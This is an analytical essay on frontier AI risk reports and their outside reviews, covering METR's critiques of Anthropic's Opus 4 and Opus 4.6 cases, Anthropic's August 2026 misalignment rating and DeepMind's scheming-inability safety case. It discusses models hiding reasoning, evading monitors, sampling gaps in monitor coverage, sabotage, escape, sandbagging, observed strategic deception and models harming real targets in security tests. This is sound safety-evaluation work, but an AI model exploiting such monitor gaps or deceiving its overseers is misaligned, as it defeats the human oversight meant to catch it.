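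| Claim | Information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Claim 1: unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Mostly agree |
| Claim 3: no stable dangerous goals | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Mostly agree |

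"Non-critical" means that METR found at least one significant problem but did not think it significantly affected the conclusion. METR rated nothing "critical".

METR agrees with the overall conclusion more fully than with two of the claims that support it, a difference that a single confidence level would have hidden. Its agreement with the conclusion also rests on other evidence, including its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete.

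An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had revised the report in response to many of METR's points, but some of the remaining issues were new, so the totals do not show exactly how many it resolved. The ratings therefore apply to an argument that METR had already helped improve.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters for Claim 2 because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to leave such thoughts out.

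METR also complained that Anthropic does not make clear which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's list of load-bearing claims only partly answers this. For Claim 2, Anthropic cites earlier models, general unreliability and the sabotage tests, but METR wanted it to specify which of these mattered more. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it makes the confidence statement much harder to check, because a reader who finds a flaw in one piece of evidence cannot tell how much less confident Anthropic should be.

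METR's main disagreement is about the word "complex" in Claim 2. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and used the result to argue that the model could not be deceiving the audit. But recognising a test and behaving well in it may be simple. METR thinks the model could have learned to do this by something like instinct, without revealing it in its written reasoning. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. METR therefore wrote that Anthropic's conclusions about the model's inclinations and the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident".

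Anthropic had cited two exercises as evidence that its audit worked. In both, auditors found the flaw in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR replied that those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the exercises were weak evidence that auditors would catch something subtle or rare. Anthropic has since begun to test this by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work.

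The defeater "slightly reduced" METR's confidence in the overall conclusion. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4, but it gave no probability before or after the adjustment. METR's "agree" is also only as precise as the claim it applies to. METR calls the risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body of the review, apparently interchangeably. Anthropic later treated these as different ratings when it raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

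## From a staff survey to "very low" risk: Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". Its argument starts with a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 and ends with the claim that the risk would still be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report established it.

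The risk comes from AI that could do most of the research and development in fields such as energy, robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Anthropic describes three dangers. Fast progress could shift power within and between nations, for instance by giving an authoritarian government a lasting lead. Models with dangerous goals could exploit their role in research to cause unlimited harm. AI that improves AI could speed up progress so much that many other risks arise at once. Anthropic thinks the stakes could be several times those of any other risk in the report, but it rates the risk low because it considers Opus 4.6 not capable enough.

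### Why the argument depended on a survey

Anthropic had built a set of proxy tasks to rule out the ability to do a researcher's job. Failing them would have been evidence that the model lacked this ability, but passing them leaves the question mostly open, because the job involves more than the tasks.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks. One was to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model reached a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. On a suite of small research projects it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. On a set of 45 software problems it solved 21.24 on average, narrowly missing the pass mark of 22.5, but Anthropic uses that set to test for a lower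 level of ability.

The remaining evidence was a survey of staff and an early attempt to measure whether AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for a year, but it had "low confidence" in that estimate. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its determination "rests primarily on" the survey.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

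Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that each of the five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold.

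Checking inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only answers that implied a higher risk. It would not have found out if any of the other eleven employees had misread the question, so the checks could only lower the number of positive answers. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

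In March 2026 METR believed that all five had changed their answers. While preparing a second review, it learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered, so the phrase "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

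Anthropic had also asked staff to assume only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the risk report omits the word "modest". The omission matters because, according to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding and tools.

### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%. If all sixteen had put it at 40%, Anthropic would have received sixteen reassuring answers, even though a 40% chance is not very low.

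Surveying more people would not have helped, because even if 1,600 employees had all chosen the same answer, their average estimate could still have been anywhere from 0 to 50%. Multiplying the answers together would not work either. 0.4^16, which is less than one in two million, is the chance that sixteen independent events all happen, and these employees were all forecasting the same event. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accordingly classifies the coarse answer options as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one.

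The survey could still help show whether the model has the ability. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, but said it would expect a model beyond the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its internal research areas. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% credence that Opus 4.6 has the ability, and thinks the actual answers are five times as probable if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. The reader's odds then fall from 1:4 to 1:20, which is a probability of just under 5%. That is a large change from a small survey, but 5% is still about fifty times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues give as an example for catastrophe.

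But nobody has measured how well the survey detects the ability, so the factor of five is a guess. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that employees could judge the upper limits of a model they had hardly used. Anthropic had deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people without much experience of a model may not have an informed opinion about it.

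The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees on the form that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached "ASL-4", the level at which the company's policy then required stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was appropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but that the framing could have made employees understate what the model could do.

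### From one job to a catastrophe

Even if the survey had proved that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have needed several more steps to reach its conclusion.

The claim that the model cannot fully automate AI research follows easily, because a model that cannot do the most junior job cannot do everyone's. The survey used a threshold from an older version of Anthropic's policy, which concerned the work of a single entry-level researcher. The version that took effect in late February concerned the work of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic could therefore consistently place Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" for the entry-level threshold and call it "far from" full automation.

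AI could also be dangerous without fully automating research. METR describes a case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even if people remained essential. Anthropic's threshold includes models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, so ruling out full automation addresses only part of the threshold.

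Survey respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic argued in the April 2026 system card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubled productivity, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for example, doubling the pace would take four times the effort. This argument makes the survey figures less alarming, but Anthropic had low confidence in the direct measurement of the pace of progress.

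Anthropic's conclusion also covers research in other fields. Anthropic treats AI research as an "early proxy" for these fields, meaning that AI should be able to automate AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields.

The last step is from ability to catastrophe. If A stands for the model's ability to automate research, the probability of a catastrophe is

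P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

The formula helps Anthropic's case because a model could have the ability without causing a catastrophe. If P(A) were 40%, the first term would be only 0.4% if the chance of catastrophe given A were 1%, and 4% if it were 10%. But Anthropic gives no figure for that chance. It calls catastrophic impacts "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly all research, and says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. Its case therefore depends on P(A) being very small, which the survey answers cannot show. The second term includes catastrophes from acceleration without full automation, and the survey was not designed to measure those.

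Anthropic also uses two different labels for the risk without explaining the difference. In its discussion of capabilities, it says the model's limits are sufficient to consider the risk "low for the time being", but its overall rating is "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, describes the later rating for automated research as staying at "low", though with less conviction. Someone who had read only the summary table in the February report would have seen the later rating as a rise from "very low".

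### Why METR could agree with the conclusion and reject the argument

METR rated the parts of the argument separately, using the three-part method it had used for the 2025 pilot report. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it gave a rating of "Uncertain" on whether the first claim was sufficient to consider the risk low.

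METR wrote that if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough of it. Anthropic privately shared an analysis of how staff used the model, results from an index of general capability, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but not enough to show that the risk was very low.

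Evidence from outside the company persuaded METR. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

METR's position is coherent because a reviewer's credence can draw on everything the reviewer knows, while the report's support for its conclusion depends only on what the report contains. Suppose that, from the report alone, a reviewer would assign a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) to the model being able to automate research. If the evidence from outside the report is twenty times as probable when the model lacks this ability, the odds become 1 to 180, or about 0.6%. The reviewer can then believe that the model lacks the ability and also say that the report does not show it. If someone later demonstrated that the model could automate a field of research, that would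 refute the belief but not the criticism of the report.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already reached a similar position in February. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argued that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards but that its system for deciding this had "broken down". He objected to Anthropic relying on an employee survey to go ahead once its own tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

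### Evidence that arrives after release

METR had already used evidence from public deployment in March, when it reviewed a separate assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident, though it did not say by how much, if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

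Uneventful use is stronger evidence that a problem is absent if people would have noticed the problem. If Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, many users would have a commercial reason to make it do so, and some would advertise the result. If they had a 90% chance of discovering and publicising the ability within a few months, hearing nothing in that time would reduce a 5% credence in it to about 0.5%. Users can also search for good scaffolding much more widely than a red team can.

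Silence is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model that acted on a hidden goal only in rare circumstances, and concealed what it had done, could look harmless for a long time. If the public had only a 20% chance of noticing sabotage within weeks, silence over that period would reduce a 5% credence in sabotage to about 4%.

None of this evidence exists when a company decides whether to release a model. Anthropic uses its models internally first, and it ran a pilot of Opus 4.6 with outside users, but such trials involve fewer people and less time. The company can also cite the record of earlier models, which is relevant only if the new model resembles them. METR thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance about the newer one.

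A good deployment record also provides little evidence about a more capable successor. Anthropic (2025) left most such evidence out of its pilot report on Opus 4 so that the analysis could apply to later models. METR's agreement with the February rating, by contrast, covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, not Mythos Preview. A model that stays inside the company builds up no public record. Anthropic disclosed such a model in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

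### A better survey, and who may publish the criticism

METR suggested adding the answer "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees enter any percentage. Percentages would be more useful, because they would show how much employees disagreed and Anthropic could compare them with what happened over the next three months. A "<1%" option would narrow the range but would not make poorly informed employees better judges. METR also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and describing how long each person had used the model and what access they had.

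In the March review, METR asked for stricter tests to replace the survey of 16 employees, and said it was still feasible to design tests that put an upper limit on what current models can do. In May it suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

Anthropic had meanwhile surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it published the answers without doing so. It called the results "consistent with" the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz, with a correction from a reader, thought they were also consistent with the model being one. If the answers fit both possibilities about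 equally well, their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the survey less weight and relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. It conceded that with this judgement it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to others. To illustrate the judgement, it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

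Outside review can test a judgement like that, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews. METR explained that the review process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing from the May review, while METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. A veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. This is less of a problem here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none followed, and because the May review is critical.

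METR published its original May review alongside a version that anticipates Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends the original (METR, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

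## Why Anthropic's misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February. But it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The new rating could therefore be Anthropic's estimate of the risk, or a label more cautious than its estimate.

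### The labels before August

Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", with varying qualifications, since its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4.

| Date | Models | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
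| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" | Axios |

Anthropic states these ratings without numbers, although its policy page describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Zvi Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages of the August report, doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

Readers can at most rank the labels, and even the ranking is loose. In April, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" and also warned that it would need faster progress on safeguards "if we are to keep risks low". In the warning, "low" seems to include "very low", just as "unlikely" includes "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. In August, the two labels did not overlap, like the ODNI bands.

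Anthropic did not say in April how close Mythos Preview was to the upper end of "very low", so the change to "low" could reflect a large or small increase since then.

Anthropic may also have broadened its definition of the risk, which can raise a rating even if the models stay the same. In February, it called this threat "sabotage". By April, it was counting harm from any misaligned action, "whether or not the increase in risk is intended by the model".

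### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. "Expected" harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. "Unmitigated" harm is what remains despite monitoring, security and other safeguards. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave). Because the computation only has to be capable of influencing the output, a model can be misaligned without showing any sign of it.

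The analysis covers eight pathways to catastrophe. They include undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping to outside computers and influencing decisions within major governments. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic splits the risk from these pathways into three parts:

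covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each part is a product of three factors:

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities. They are true by definition, but they help only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims:

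| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Unknown misalignment that is severe but context-dependent has low expected harm (Anthropic is less sure of this than of Claim 3) |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
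| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The eight pathways are a sufficient model of the threat |
| 8 | Risk from engineered misalignment is low |

Claim 2 is limited to harm because Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave. Anthropic argues that they do so mostly while trying to complete a task. Claims 3 and 4 rest on experience with earlier models, alignment tests and internal use. Claim 4 is weaker because context-dependent misalignment has fewer chances to appear. Claims 7 and 8 cover other pathways and misalignment that someone creates deliberately, which the three-part sum omits. Anthropic argues that few people would have a motive to create misalignment deliberately and that it would be hard to hide.

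Several factors in the equation depend on Claim 1, which is not itself a factor. Covert capability is a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If models lack this ability, the absence of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but models that have it could be severely misaligned without Anthropic observing it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

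The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests of whether models can reason without writing down the steps, keep thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was the first to do better than Mythos Preview on these tests. Its performance on one of them, LinuxArena, was 1.6 to 2.1 times higher.

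Anthropic had meanwhile put a stronger model in its main monitoring system. Mythos 5.1 without extended thinking (long written reasoning) evaded this new monitor 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against the old one. With extended thinking, the figures were 13.9% and 15%. Anthropic concluded that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker. That is consistent with how it defines covert capability, which is relative to its own oversight, so the claim can stay true as models get better at hiding if the monitors also improve.

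A better monitor helps only with the traffic it checks. Anthropic's main argument for Claim 5 is that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then intervene. According to ai.rud.is, the monitors check all completions with extended thinking from common agent software, 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

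If a model makes ten attempts and each has an independent 25% chance of landing in the monitor's sample, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. At 0.2% per attempt, that chance falls to about 2%, and it would take nearly 350 attempts to reach 50%. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind the higher rating all occurred in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

### What a product of verbal labels leaves open

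An example with assumed numbers shows how imprecise the result is when the factors are words. Suppose "low" means 1–10% and "very low" means 0.1–1%. Harm here is the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe within a year if no safeguard stopped it, so the total is a yearly probability.

| Factor | Anthropic's rating | Assumed range | Single value | Value if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
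| Known: probability | already observed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Known: harm | low | 1–10% | 3% | 3% |
| Known: unmitigated share | low | 1–10% | 3% | 30% |
| Pervasive: probability | very low | 0.1–1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Pervasive: harm | none | 10–100% | 30% | 30% |
| Pervasive: unmitigated share | somewhat low | 10–50% | 20% | 80% |
| Context-dependent: probability × harm | low | 1–10% | 3% | 10% |
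| Context-dependent: unmitigated share | low | 1–10% | 3% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **0.02–2.5%** | **0.2%** | **4.6%** |

The top of the range is about 120 times the bottom, yet both fit the same words. The bottom is well below the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, and the top is 25 times that limit.

The total would reach either end of its range only if every factor did. That would be unlikely if the errors were independent, but five of the eight factors depend on Claim 1. If Claim 1 is false, those five rise together and the total goes from 0.2% to 4.6%.

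Anthropic publishes numerical ranges for one threat, a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor, a 400-fold difference. With ten such actors, it would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the low and high estimates he reports. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, but readers can at least dispute them, whereas the misalignment rating has no such numbers to examine.

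### A higher rating from the same argument

Anthropic explained in September that it had raised the rating because of "increased uncertainty" after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". In those incidents, AI models in security tests took harmful actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's tests when it published the August report.

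The incidents are evidence about how well developers can predict and control what their models do, even if they provide little direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

ai.rud.is calls the increase a "precautionary bump". On this interpretation, Anthropic still thinks the risk is very low, but it published a higher label as a safety margin in case it is wrong. The label is then partly a decision, and proof that the risk was very low would not show that the decision was a mistake. Readers also cannot recover Anthropic's estimate from the label, because they don't know how large the margin is.

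Alternatively, "low" could be the estimate itself. If risk means expected harm, Anthropic has to include the possibility that its argument is wrong. Let q be the probability that Claim 1 is false:

expected risk = (1 − q) × risk if Claim 1 is true + q × risk if Claim 1 is false

With the totals from the example, the expected risk is about 0.29% if q is 2%, and about 0.64% if the incidents raise q to 10%. The argument still gives a risk of 0.2% if Claim 1 is true, but at the higher q, over 70% of the expected risk comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Anthropic could then say without contradiction that its arguments support "very low" and that the risk is "low".

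Doubts about the argument behind an estimate close to zero usually raise the estimate, because the true value could be much higher but only slightly lower. Uncertainty doesn't raise every estimate. Someone who thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 40% or 60% should still put the chance of heads at 50%.

The second interpretation fits Anthropic's definition of risk better, but the company's wording is closer to the first, because an argument that leaves out the chance that it is wrong cannot support "very low" as a rating of total expected harm. The Next Web quotes an internal review, written by Claude, that calls the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested inside the company".

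If the higher rating includes a safety margin, Anthropic could lower it again whenever it decided that it no longer needed the margin, whereas lowering a rating that reflects a higher estimate would require evidence, such as transcripts showing that the incidents had no bearing on Claim 1.

Anthropic raised its rating in response to greater uncertainty only for misalignment. In the same report, it rated the risk for automated research "low" and, as quoted by Axios, said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. It kept the "low" rating for novel chemical and biological weapons and warned of substantial uncertainty. The three "low" ratings are therefore not directly comparable.

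An intelligence analyst following ODNI's standards could have left the likelihood at "very low" and reported lower confidence in a separate sentence. That would have shown readers what had changed, but people who read only the summary ratings would have missed the change.

### Objections to the argument

Mowshowitz denies that the arguments supported "very low" in the first place. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" and "very low" are adjacent bands, the total must be at least "low". If "low" is only an upper limit, the total could still be very low, but Claim 8 doesn't show that it is. Anthropic could answer that Claim 8 excludes engineered misalignment from the analysis, so "very low" applies only to the remaining risk. But then the analysis would omit a risk that may be larger than the risk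 being rated.

He objects to Claim 7 because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it would deal with each. Those explanations would be good evidence about other threats only if the eight pathways were like a held-out test set, meaning they had not influenced the defences. The rest of the case for Claim 7 is mostly that Anthropic thought carefully and found no further pathways, with no measure of how many such a search would miss.

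Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, it has already escaped Anthropic's detection methods, so safeguards that rely on detection would probably fail too. This argument is convincing, but it matters little as long as Claim 3 holds. In the example, raising the unmitigated share of pervasive harm from 20% to 100% increases the total only from about 0.2% to 0.27%, because the probability of pervasive misalignment is only 0.3%.

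The objection to Claim 3 is therefore more important. Anthropic says evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them much more, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

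Reading the arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better ones and assumed that Anthropic had published the best it could find. He is inclined to call the risk "medium", but he still considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely. His disagreement with Anthropic may therefore be partly about what the labels mean.

Anthropic concedes some of these points in its list of limitations. It says it may have misjudged its models' covert capabilities and that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic partly addressed that complaint by raising the rating, although it attributed the increase to the incidents and not to these limitations.

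Anthropic also disclosed a problem that bears directly on Claim 1. Training that scores a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its thoughts, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to scoring in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks. METR had raised the same issue about Opus 4 in 2025.

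### The February rating that Anthropic corrected

The August report also says that the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons was "low" in February. Anthropic had rated it "very low but not negligible" at the time, relying on classifiers that block dangerous requests.

Anthropic had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and the logging of what they would have flagged. In the February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

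The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap to look for misuse. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

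The check was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, where their requests would have looked like part of the work. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. If one of the 378 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon, the chance that staff read it was about 8%. If ten were, the chance that staff read at least one was about 57%. The second figure is more relevant given Anthropic's argument that serious help would require sustained use over weeks, since a serious attacker would probably have left many transcripts.

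The discovery refuted a premise of the February rating, that the classifiers covered all the traffic that mattered. The rating remained "low, but still not negligible" in Anthropic's September system card, months after the gap had closed. This may be partly because the discovery had made Anthropic think "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely, as it wrote in August.

Anthropic rated four risks in February and has since corrected one of the ratings because of a fault that already existed at publication. Four ratings are too few to estimate how often such faults occur, but even a small chance of one matters when the estimated risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the safeguards work as described and 2% if they have an undiscovered gap. A 5% chance of such a gap then roughly doubles the expected risk, to about 0.2%.

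## Grading the evidence: the outside review of Google DeepMind's inability case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm even if it had bad goals, because it lacked abilities it would need. In April 2026 a group of outside reviewers graded the evidence for this argument on a verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". Their grades describe how much the test results should change a reader's credence, but not what that credence should be afterwards.

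### DeepMind's argument and its tests

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or the company's decisions. It would have to match the most skilled humans at stealth, which is the ability to get around oversight undetected. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it operates in. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

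The evidence comes from sixteen proxy tasks. In five stealth tasks, the model must reach a devious goal without arousing suspicion, and testers compare its score with that of people who attempt the same task. The other eleven tasks cover situational awareness, and mostly test whether the model detects and changes a setting in its own environment that blocks its progress.

Google published results from 50 trials in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational-awareness tasks, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. Its success rates were low on three of the five stealth tasks. On the other two, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, which Google describes as similar to human performance. Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold for this risk.

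Fifty failures in a row are strong evidence about a single task. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 6% would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. But that figure applies only to this model on this task, with the tools and prompts the testers gave it. To conclude that Gemini is unable to scheme, DeepMind also has to assume that a model able to scheme in deployment would have passed the tasks, and that Gemini did not deliberately underperform.

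Google later relied on the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness, having solved one of four stealth tasks and three of eleven situational-awareness tasks. Google calls the approach exploratory and has not tied it to explicit criteria for accepting risk, but still cited the model's inability as its reason for discounting deception that testers had observed.

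### Who reviewed the case, and how

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The team knew about safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had helped to develop. The method requires that no credible doubt that could change the conclusion remain.

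The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether DeepMind had unpublished material that would fill the gaps they found.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not converge too early. The team then checked the argument step by step for defeaters, drew up its own model of the deployed system, and worked out how such a system could cause severe harm. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. Reviewers with that aim will nearly always find some defeaters, so the number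 they found matters less than how serious each one is.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision and found that it did not define severe harm, clearly describe the deployed system or set a target for acceptable risk. Those omissions would matter less in a research paper, but the reviewers' doubts about what the tests measure apply in either case.

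### Confirmation as a likelihood ratio

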